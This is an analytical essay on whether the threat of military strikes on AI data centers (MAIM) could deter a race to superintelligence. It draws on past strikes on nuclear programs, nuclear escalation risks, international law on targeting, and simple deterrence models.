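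The 16 cases suggest that peacetime strikes caused modest delays and wartime strikes were less effective, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The peacetime result depends on very little evidence. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two such strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Both targets had concentrated their facilities in one place.

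Wartime attackers often had to strike more than once. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, a material Germany needed for its reactors, and set production back by only a few months. When Germany tried to move the heavy water out by ferry the next year, saboteurs sank the ferry. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times in the 1980s, and the West German builders never finished it. Fuhrmann and Kreps think attacks can "stigmatize" a program in this way, keeping foreign suppliers away even when the damage can be repaired.

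The attacks that caused real delay came well before the target country was close to having a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. Strikes on chip factories to slow AI development would raise the same problem.

### Syria's reactor in 2007

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. The reactor was not yet running. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush had no doubt that the US Air Force could do it, but he wrote in his memoir that attacking a sovereign country with no warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback".

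Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018. Israeli leaders hoped that if they kept quiet, President Bashar al-Assad could play down the attack and would feel less pressure to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, bulldozed the ruins and did not strike back. Few foreign leaders criticized Israel, whereas the whole Security Council had condemned the Osirak raid.

Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's Al-Kibar reactor came closest to a clean success among past strikes on nuclear programs. Syria is not known to have tried again, although civil war broke out four years later and might have ended the program anyway. The strike was kept quiet because both governments wanted it that way. Syria had been hiding the reactor from inspectors and couldn't protest its loss without admitting what it was. A strike on a large AI data center would be much harder to keep quiet because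 the site's customers would notice the outage.

### The June 2025 attacks on Iran

Iran's program was a much harder target. It was spread over many sites, and one enrichment plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that bombing the program's sites would work. They thought there were too many to destroy, that attackers might not know about all of them, and that Iran had the experts to rebuild fairly quickly. They also thought an attack was less likely than press coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly.

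That last condition changed in 2024, when Israel and Iran openly attacked each other's territory for the first time. On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites and killing its nuclear scientists. On June 22 the United States joined in, attacking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attacks on nuclear facilities had ended by June 24, according to the IAEA (2026).

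Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and killed about 30 people. It retaliated against the United States with more restraint, giving warning before it fired on Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and killing nobody there.

Estimates of the damage differed widely. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. In an early assessment that leaked, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by a few months. American officials later put the delay at about two years. Israeli intelligence thought the strikes had damaged the sites but not destroyed the program. Iran first called the damage superficial and then admitted it was serious.

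The damage to the known plants has lasted. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. In October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since the attacks, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). For those plants, "a few months" now looks too short. But Iran may have left them unrepaired because it expected more bombing, not because it was unable to rebuild.

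### Missing uranium and absent inspectors

It is much less clear what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Just before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA thinks that could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the stockpile estimate dates from June 13, 2025, and that the agency can't establish how much uranium Iran has now or where it is.

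Iran's uranium stockpile resembles the model weights of an AI project. Large installations do a great deal of work to produce either one, and both can outlast the installations. The uranium still needs some enrichment and the weights need chips to run on, but either would give a state a long head start over one starting from nothing. Unlike weights, uranium cannot be copied, so Iran had to hide or move its only stock.

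Iran may also have an enrichment plant that nobody outside the country has seen. On June 12, 2025, it told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Fuhrmann and Kreps were right to worry about unknown sites, though the bombing wrecked the known ones more thoroughly than their article suggested was likely.

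Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day. After the attacks, Iran shut them out, then agreed in Cairo on September 9 to procedures for their return (IAEA, 2026), but took no steps to carry out the agreement. When the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iran that November, Iran's foreign minister declared the agreement terminated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

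The agency had to rely on satellite images. By February 2026, these showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium, Newsday reported. They also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not tell what it was for.

### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on February 17 and 26. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, with the stated aim of preventing an Iranian bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) reports that nuclear-related targets included a heavy water plant, a plant at Ardakan that makes uranium concentrate, and a centrifuge factory at Karaj that the attackers had also hit in 2025. La Nouvelle Tribune reports further strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, but Reuters mentions only the 2025 strikes there.

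Three months into the war, the IAEA sent its members a report with no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear program, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). The agency had little basis for changing its assessment without access to the bombed sites, so the report is weak evidence that the war had failed to slow the program.

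Iran's retaliation was far heavier than in 2025. Its missiles and drones hit targets across the Gulf, including Amazon data centers. Satellite images show damage to at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites. The war also set off a shipping crisis in the Strait of Hormuz that was still unresolved in late November.

The most intense fighting wound down in April, but negotiations over the nuclear program never got going, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. In November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused to admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected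 that inspections were really meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. By then, the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

### Is Iran a good model for MAIM?

In their defense of MAIM, published in September 2025 between the two rounds of attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja called it "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The analogy works well for the early rungs of the escalation ladder. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes a campaign, attributed mainly to Israel, that began in 2007 and included the Stuxnet worm, sabotage, the killing of scientists and, from 2021, drone attacks. Overt air strikes came only afterward.

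But the campaign did not persuade Iran to stop. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. Iran had been expanding its program since the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and restored sanctions, so sabotage was not the only cause. Still, Iran became less cautious, contrary to Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that escalating sabotage will make a rival more cautious by signaling that worse may follow.

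The bombing put the known enrichment plants out of action, so it worked better as denial than the earlier threats had as deterrence. This limited campaign corresponds roughly to the fourth rung of the MAIM ladder. Eight months later, the attackers started a war that killed Iran's supreme leader, which belongs on the top rung. This is one case, but it suggests that a strike can lead to a larger one if it leaves doubt about what survived.

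The loss of inspections is a bigger problem for the analogy. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" because they expect rivals under threat to come to accept verification. But Iran now argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while America threatens to attack it, and it accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for strikes.

A defender of MAIM could reply that Iran was never part of a mutual arrangement. Iran couldn't threaten American or Israeli nuclear facilities in return, and nobody offered to let it inspect those facilities. If two powers could each disable the other's AI projects, both might gain from inspections. The reply is fair, but it means the Iranian case isn't evidence of how MAIM would work between equals.

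### Why the United States left China's bomb alone

A closer parallel comes from the early 1960s, when the United States feared that China would soon have nuclear weapons and President Kennedy seriously considered using force to prevent it. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In *International Security*, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson later reconstructed the debate from declassified documents.

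In July 1963, Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or at least accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. China was formally still a Soviet ally, so attacking without his consent could have brought in the Soviet Union.

Under President Johnson, officials also came to doubt that the danger justified an attack. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. China would have good reason to be cautious, because the United States could destroy it. An attack might miss plants that intelligence hadn't found, and China could rebuild, so the United States would suffer serious political damage and gain only a delay.

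In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, though they left open a strike if war broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb the next month. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid on the plants they thought most important might have missed the source of its uranium.

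Robert Johnson's argument might not apply to superintelligence. He could tolerate a Chinese bomb because American nuclear weapons would still deter China from using it. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to neutralize its own nuclear weapons would have a much stronger reason to attack than the United States had in 1964. But officials who doubted that superintelligence would do this could make much the same case for waiting as Johnson did.

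Other governments have also weighed strikes and decided against them. In 1994, the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities, and William Perry, the defense secretary, later said he had been prepared to risk a war. Officials worried about military losses, and a diplomatic deal ended the crisis. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

India came close to striking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Indira Gandhi approved the attack, but the government called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared international condemnation. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear installations in 1984, and Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid could well have started a war. In 1988, the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every year since 1992. Like rivals under MAIM, each could have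 struck the other's program, but they dealt with the danger by putting the facilities off limits.

### Targets that already had nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union's threat against China in 1969 is the case most like a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's AI project. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that March. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier, but it had few weapons and limited means of delivering them. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Nixon administration made clear that it opposed the idea.

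The Soviet Union's reasons for holding back are harder to establish, because many of its records remain closed. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, gave a secondhand account in which the defense minister wanted to use nuclear weapons against China, while another senior officer warned that a few bombs would not defeat so large a country and would draw the Soviet Union into an endless war. Historians have also suggested that Soviet leaders feared even a few Chinese nuclear weapons, or that they never meant to attack and only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. China agreed to border talks that autumn, but it also put its forces on alert and kept its nuclear program.

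So the threat may have worked as diplomacy while doing nothing to stop the weapons. It also carried a serious risk of war by mistake. Chinese leaders feared a Soviet attack enough to leave Beijing in October.

Few other cases involve a target with nuclear weapons. Some Americans called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but President Eisenhower's national security policy rejected preventive war. Libya wanted to attack Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona after the Osirak raid but couldn't find a partner. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War. They missed by a wide margin, and Israel, under American pressure, did not retaliate. Iraq was already at war and losing, so its attack is a poor guide to what a great power would do in peacetime.

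No state has carried out a preventive strike on the nuclear program of a great power that already had the bomb. The obvious explanation is fear of retaliation, but there is also less reason to attack once it is too late to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons. MAIM differs because a nuclear-armed state is about to gain a further and possibly decisive advantage.

The Cold War also provides some evidence about whether states will attack a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programs. The Soviet Union developed hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles after it had the atomic bomb, and both superpowers worked on missile defenses that might have weakened the other's deterrent. Each side found some of these projects alarming, but they built their own versions or negotiated limits instead of bombing each other's laboratories or factories. Superintelligence might frighten states more than any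 of those weapons did, but bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centers to stop it would go further than either superpower went against the other's weapons programs in four decades of rivalry.

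## Would a state dare to strike a nuclear-armed rival's data centers?

Before bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centers, a leader would have to weigh the danger of letting the project continue against the danger of starting a war. A simple inequality, not taken from any published source, captures the choice:

r × D > q × N

On the left, r is how much the strike would lower the rival's chance of dominating, and D is how bad the leader thinks domination would be. On the right, q is how much the strike would raise the chance of nuclear war, and N is how bad that war would be. The strike makes sense to the leader only if the left side is larger.

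If the two outcomes seem equally bad, a strike makes sense only if it lowers the chance of domination (r) by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war (q). By the earlier estimate, destroying the five largest American sites would set the United States back about two months. If that lowered the chance of American domination by two percentage points, which is a guess, the strike would be a mistake for China whenever it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than two points. Most strikes on data centers would cause only a short delay, which can justify only a small added risk of nuclear war.

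### Would the victim use nuclear weapons?

American policy leaves open whether a strike on a data center could bring a nuclear response. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include a major non-nuclear attack. A commentary from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, quotes the review's examples, which include attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States or its allies. A commercial data center would seem to count as civilian infrastructure. The commentary calls the list unprecedented, but two of the review's main authors told reporters that it didn't change when a president might order a nuclear strike, according to Defense News (2018).

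The policy still applied in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reports that the Biden administration's 2022 review also allowed a nuclear response to extreme non-nuclear attacks, and that Pentagon officials have confirmed they will keep the policy. One of them, Pentagon policy chief Elbridge Colby, told senators in March that the 2018 version was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. Colby also wants more limited nuclear options for crises in which national survival is not at stake (Arms Control Association, 2026). These would make a nuclear reply to a strike on data centers somewhat more credible.

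Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 review as a warning that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be riskier still. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American threats to argue the opposite. They argue that a vague threat can deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. That is a reasonable point, but the threat in their example protects infrastructure. If it deters rivals from attacking the power grid, it probably also discourages them from bombing data centers, which MAIM requires them to be willing to do.

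China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", in a 2019 policy paper reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). This promise rules out a nuclear response to an American conventional strike, but an American president could not count on it, because Chinese leaders might think the strike was the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. China's warheads numbered in the low 600s through 2024 and were on track to pass 1,000, according to a Pentagon report summarized by Erickson (2025), a China specialist at the US Naval War College.

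Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear threats don't need to be very believable to deter an attack, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. He thinks the American and Chinese arsenals may both strongly discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure. Smaller attacks might carry little risk of a nuclear response, but nobody, including the victim, can be sure beforehand how small an attack must be to avoid one.

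Hitting one or two data centers is relatively safe for the attacker but achieves little, while a strike big enough to cause years of delay could look like the start of a general war.

The attacker's own nuclear weapons would also restrain the victim. A president who answered the loss of some buildings with a nuclear strike would risk one in return, so conventional retaliation is more likely. Mueller doubts that threatening to hit the attacker's own data centers would be enough to deter it. A state that is losing the AI race might gladly give up its weaker project to cripple a stronger one. The victim would then have to threaten something worse, and the attacker might not believe it. Mueller also notes that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders becoming similarly desperate if they were about to lose decisively.

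### Could the United States tell that the missiles were not nuclear?

Delaney thought China might be especially reluctant to fire missiles at data centers, because the United States could mistake a conventional DF-41 or DF-5B for a nuclear one. China now has another option. In December 2025, the Pentagon reported that China had fielded the DF-27, a missile with a conventional warhead and a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. Erickson (2025) writes in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* that this makes China the first country publicly assessed to have a conventional intercontinental missile in service. The DF-27 can reach Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the continental United States.

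The DF-27 only partly solves the problem that Delaney described. With a range of 8,000 kilometers, it could reach the northwestern states from the nearest part of China, but not Texas, the Midwest or the Southeast, where the five largest data centers are. To hit those with missiles from its own territory, China would still need types that the United States associates with nuclear war. The DF-27 might also be mistaken for a nuclear missile, because radar can't show what a missile carries and the Pentagon said in 2024 that the DF-27 may have a nuclear version. Erickson warns that an opponent could misjudge the warhead in a crisis.

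China could tell Washington that the missiles were conventional, though Washington might not believe it. But a handful of missiles could not disarm the United States, whose submarines at sea would survive, so the president could wait to see what landed. Waiting would be much harder if dozens of missiles were on the way, or if some seemed to be heading for command centers or missile silos.

Chinese leaders could make the same mistake about an American strike. American bombers can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. All cruise missiles on American ships and submarines are now conventional, but the Navy plans to field a nuclear one by 2032, according to the Arms Control Association. After that, China could no longer assume that a cruise missile approaching from the sea was conventional.

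### How unequal is the threat?

The United States could reach Chinese data centers far more easily than China could reach American ones. The US has submarines, aircraft carriers and allied bases close to China, and its bombers flew from Missouri to attack Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. China has no comparable bases near North America, and its bombers lack the range to hit the American interior and return home. It would have to use long-range missiles or have agents smuggle weapons into the country, which would be closer to sabotage.

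China would also have to destroy far more compute than the United States would to cut its rival's total by the same share. By the earlier estimates, the United States has roughly 27 million H100-equivalents and China about 2.8 million. Destroying 1.4 million would halve China's compute but remove only about 5% of America's.

China's compute seems to be spread over smaller sites that are harder to find, so an American attacker would not necessarily have fewer buildings to hit. American planners would need less destructive power than Chinese planners but might need better intelligence.

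Both countries also depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Washington can cut China off by changing its export rules, but Beijing would have to attack or blockade Taiwan to cut off the United States, and would lose chips that its own developers want. If the two countries bombed each other's data centers, the United States could expect to get replacement chips first.

The United States is better able to strike, but as the leader in AI it has less reason to, and it can slow China down without using military force. China has more reason to strike but is less able to, so the threat is much less mutual than MAIM's name suggests.

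Russia is a different case because it has a large nuclear arsenal and very little AI to lose. Yandex's three supercomputers are tiny by American standards, so the United States could hardly retaliate in kind. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia may therefore be the more plausible attacker, although the United States would have many other ways to retaliate.

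### Have the 2026 attacks changed what is acceptable?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that people see training an AI model as normal, legitimate business but firing missiles at a data center as "beyond the pale". They think MAIM can work only if governments come to treat training the model or building a huge data center as the act of war.

The American government has apparently attacked data centers in another country, which makes it harder for Washington to argue that such buildings are always off limits. On March 5, 2026, days after Iran first hit Amazon's data centers, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers, according to Lawfare. They were in Tehran, and one was reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. Iran also listed facilities run by Microsoft, Google and others as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure"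 that it might attack, The Intercept (2026) reported.

Such attacks still draw condemnation, however. The UN Security Council voted 13–0 on March 11 to demand that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbors, according to an opinion article from NDTV. The data center strikes also all took place in wars that had started for other reasons. They may have made it more acceptable to bomb a data center during a war, but MAIM requires that it be acceptable to start a war over a training run.

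Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, and argue that states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home and abroad once national security experts understand what superintelligence could do. They may be right about hacking, which governments already tolerate to some degree, but the prediction is harder to believe for missiles. A government could hardly call large training runs acts of aggression while its own companies were carrying them out, so it would probably have to restrain its developers first.

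### When is a private data center a lawful target?

International law has separate rules for whether a state may use force and for what it may attack once fighting begins. A strike that opened a war over AI would have to comply with both.

Under a 1977 treaty, an object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The United States never joined the treaty but accepts this definition. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, written by specialists in the law of armed conflict, applies it to the Gulf strikes. It argues that private ownership does not protect a data center, but that a company's contract with the military is not enough to make its data centers targets. The attacker has to show that the military is using that particular building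 or almost certainly will.

A data center that processes intelligence or runs AI for military operations would meet the test. If the attacker is unsure how a building is used, it must treat it as civilian and may not attack just to find out. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had struck Amazon's sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's forces. If that was the purpose, the strikes were unlawful.

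In its most important passage for MAIM, the Just Security article says that having trained an AI model in the past does not make a data center a target. A site still training a superintelligence might become one because of its future purpose, but the attacker would need strong evidence that the military was going to use the site. A commercial developer's general ambitions would not be enough. The case for targeting the site would be easier to make if the government had taken over the project, and strikes might provoke such a takeover.

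Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat such a building as one military target, so under their view an attacker doesn't have to count damage to the civilian servers inside when judging whether the harm would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker does have to count it. The American view makes American data centers easier to attack lawfully in a war, since the Pentagon buys computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Under either view, an attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries, such as those caused by a loss of medical services, but not trouble reaching a bank account alone.

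Moffet and Travers (2026) take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They consider attacks on data centers generally unlawful and Iran's strikes probable war crimes, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers in a building full of civilian ones. They also argue that governments must keep military computing physically separate from civilian computing. The Just Security article reaches no verdict on Iran. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) similarly finds that military use could be a serious argument for treating a data center as a target, but that the public record doesn't establish that these strikes were lawful. This more cautious position seems better founded, since outsiders don't know whether any military was using the buildings.

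Striking a remote campus that only trained AI would do less harm to civilians, because fewer hospitals and banks would depend on it from hour to hour. But it would be harder to show that the campus was contributing to military action.

### Can self-defense cover a project that has attacked no one?

The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other, except when the Security Council authorizes it or in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent. The traditional test, from a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain, requires a danger so immediate that it leaves no time for deliberation. Mueller notes that a war to forestall an imminent attack may be legal, but a preventive war usually is not.

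An unfinished AI model does not fit the traditional test. Some lawyers prefer a looser test, which lets a state act in its last window of opportunity to stop an attack its enemy has committed to. A defender of MAIM could argue that the last chance to stop a superintelligence comes before it is finished. But the state launching the strike would still need evidence that the builder meant to attack, and a government or company might want superintelligence for profit or protection. The argument is weaker still if the strike is meant to prevent the builder from losing control of its system, because then no state is planning an attack.

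Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for dominance as the real aggression. They argue that sabotage can be a proportionate response to a rival whose success would remove the protection that nuclear deterrence now gives everyone. Their moral argument has some force, because a state that waited for proof of hostile intent might be helpless by the time it had any. But they don't base a legal argument on the UN Charter, and the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak, which is a discouraging precedent.

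Illegality might not stop a determined state. Israel suffered little for the Osirak raid, and the United States and China could each veto a Security Council resolution against itself. The law would still affect how other countries reacted. If China struck Texas with missiles, the United States could invoke NATO's mutual defense clause, and allies would find it easier to help because the attack was plainly illegal.

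### Would leaders be frightened enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends on leaders believing that a rival's AI could destroy their state. Several security scholars doubt that it could. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective. Nuclear forces would then be easier to hide. James Fearon also expects nuclear deterrence to survive. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he concludes that states have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from reaching advanced AI first.

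If Geist and Fearon are right, a strike makes little sense, because the attacker would be risking nuclear war to prevent a danger that its own nuclear weapons could contain. Colby said in August 2026 that neither the United States nor China could absolutely dominate the other because both have nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. He was discussing nuclear strategy, not superintelligence, but officials who think this way may be slow to see an AI project as a threat to their country's existence.

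Mueller stresses that leaders can be frightened even when they are wrong. Chinese leaders might also not be afraid. They might prefer to let the United States do the expensive research, then steal the results and put them to use faster, in which case bombing American data centers would destroy work they hoped to copy. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

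Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks it is harder to deter a rival from developing military AI than from using it in a particular way. A state can hardly make a clear threat about a future capability it can't yet describe. She allows that a credible ability to hit data centers and energy supplies and disrupt access to chips might influence a rival's choices. The more serious doubt, however, is whether a government would use that ability.

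Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. States that expect domination will consider striking even if no strategist recommends it. That is true, but it doesn't make the threat credible, because a government can greatly fear a rival's AI and still fear nuclear war more.

A state could be more willing to strike during a war that had begun for another reason. Delaney and Mueller both raise the possibility of strikes on AI infrastructure during a war over Taiwan. The two sides would already be fighting, so a strike on a data center would add less to the risk of escalation, and the attacker would have a legal argument if the building had any military use. Wartime strikes are therefore considerably more credible than peacetime ones, but a threat that is credible only after war breaks out would do little to restrain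 an AI project in peacetime.

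## Would the threat make a rival stop?

A government racing for superintelligence may carry on even if it believes that its rival will bomb its data centers. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) says that halting has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its program either way. Halting makes that loss certain, whereas a state that carries on might finish before the attack comes.

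### When halting costs as much as being bombed

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this argument. Let G be what the state gains if its project survives, K what it loses if a strike destroys the project, and H what it gets by halting. If s is the chance of a successful strike, carrying on is worth (1 − s)G − sK on average. The threat deters the state when halting is worth more than that, which means

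s > (G − H) ÷ (G + K)

If the two costs are equal, a successful strike leaves the state as well off as halting would, so −K equals H. The right-hand side is then 1, which means carrying on is as bad as halting only if a successful strike is certain.

In practice, a state loses somewhat less by halting than by being struck. If it halts, it keeps its buildings and chips and can rent them to customers. At Epoch's prices, replacing a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion, and a strike might also kill people. So let G be 10, H be 0 and K be 1. The chance of a successful strike must then exceed 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. That would be very hard to achieve, because the attack would have to reach many sites in a large country.

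The value of s needed to deter the builder rises with the size of the prize, G. If G is 100 instead of 10, s must exceed 0.99. The prospect of world domination gives rivals a reason to attack, but it also gives the builder a reason to accept enormous risks.

Fear of losing control of the system makes the builder easier to deter. Suppose the builder sees a 75% chance of gaining 10 and a 25% chance of losing 20 in a disaster. The project is then worth 2.5 on average, so s only has to exceed 0.71. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds something similar in a mathematical model of two states racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A state that expects to suffer in a catastrophe it helps cause is partly deterred by its own fear, but that fear does less to stop a state that cheats in order to finish first.

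### Why delay leads to punishment

The inequality helps explain why Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial toward punishment when sabotage only delays a project. Denial keeps K small, so s has to be very high. A government that can't raise s can raise K instead by threatening further harm. If that threat raises K from 1 to 10, s only has to exceed 0.5.

The calculation so far treats a successful strike as the end of the project. If the project survives and finishes late, the attacker needs even more punishment. Suppose a late finish is still worth 6 to the builder. Even a strike that is certain to come then leaves it better off than halting unless the punishment costs more than 6. If the chance of a strike is 50%, the punishment has to cost more than 16:

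0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (6 − 16) = 0

A strike that ended the project would need a punishment of only 10 at the same odds. So if strikes only delay a project, Rehman and colleagues may have overestimated how well MAIM deters, because a bombed state still has its researchers, its model weights and a reduced program, while a state that halts has given the program up.

Punishment is more dangerous because it extends the attack beyond data centers, which removes the main limit on the conflict. A state that loses only a data center can tell its public that the enemy wanted to stop one project. If it also loses ports or military bases, it has much more reason to think a general war has begun. A harsher threat is also harder to believe. If doubling the punishment halves the chance that the attacker will carry it out, the threat is no stronger than before.

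A very close race could make delay more useful than it appears from these numbers. American and Chinese developers are probably only months apart, so a delay of a few months might make the leader lose its lead, and finishing late might be worth little. But the attacker would gain this advantage only if it kept developing its own AI, which would give the country it bombed the same reason to bomb it back.

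Not every government decides by the average outcome. With a K of 1 and an 80% chance of a successful strike, carrying on is still worth 1.2 on average, but the builder loses everything it has invested four times out of five. Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might halt at those odds, and he counts this in MAIM's favor. But he argues that fear, ambition or pressure at home might make leaders less cautious than usual. He adds that because private companies do most of the work, a government can carry on by leaving them alone, while halting means acting against its own companies and perhaps giving up its chance of winning.

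Abecassis adds that neither country seems content with its position. China wants to match or overtake the United States through science and technology, and some Americans want to use AI to defend Western values against a rising China. A government that already feels it is losing ground will find halting harder to accept. His critique and RAND's are not fully independent, since he takes much of his framework from *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, who wrote the RAND commentary with two others.

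### What a state gets for halting

Halting is much more attractive if the rival halts too. The table shows how likely a successful strike must be to deter the builder, for different values of halting. It keeps G at 10 and assumes that a successful strike ends the project.

| What follows if the builder halts | Value of halting (H) | Chance needed with little punishment (K = 1) | Chance needed with heavy punishment (K = 10) |
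|---|---|---|---|
| The rival races on and gains the advantage | −5 | No chance is high enough | 0.75 |
| The builder neither gains nor loses | 0 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| The rival halts too, and both are safer | 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

When the punishment is small, the prospect of a joint halt lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.55, almost as far as raising K to 10 does, and nobody has to threaten a wider war. If the rival keeps racing, the builder may prefer being bombed to halting, and denial alone can't deter it.

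Delaney argues that if China attacked American AI projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate. But if China were worried enough to attack, it might also agree to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown, which would make the slowdown easier for the United States to accept.

A joint halt is difficult to reach. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the US and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in the model, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Sabotage can therefore be the expected outcome without deterring either side.

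Root then adds new weapons made possible by AGI, repeated rounds of play and the option of striking first, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse of AI or systems that don't do what their builders intend.

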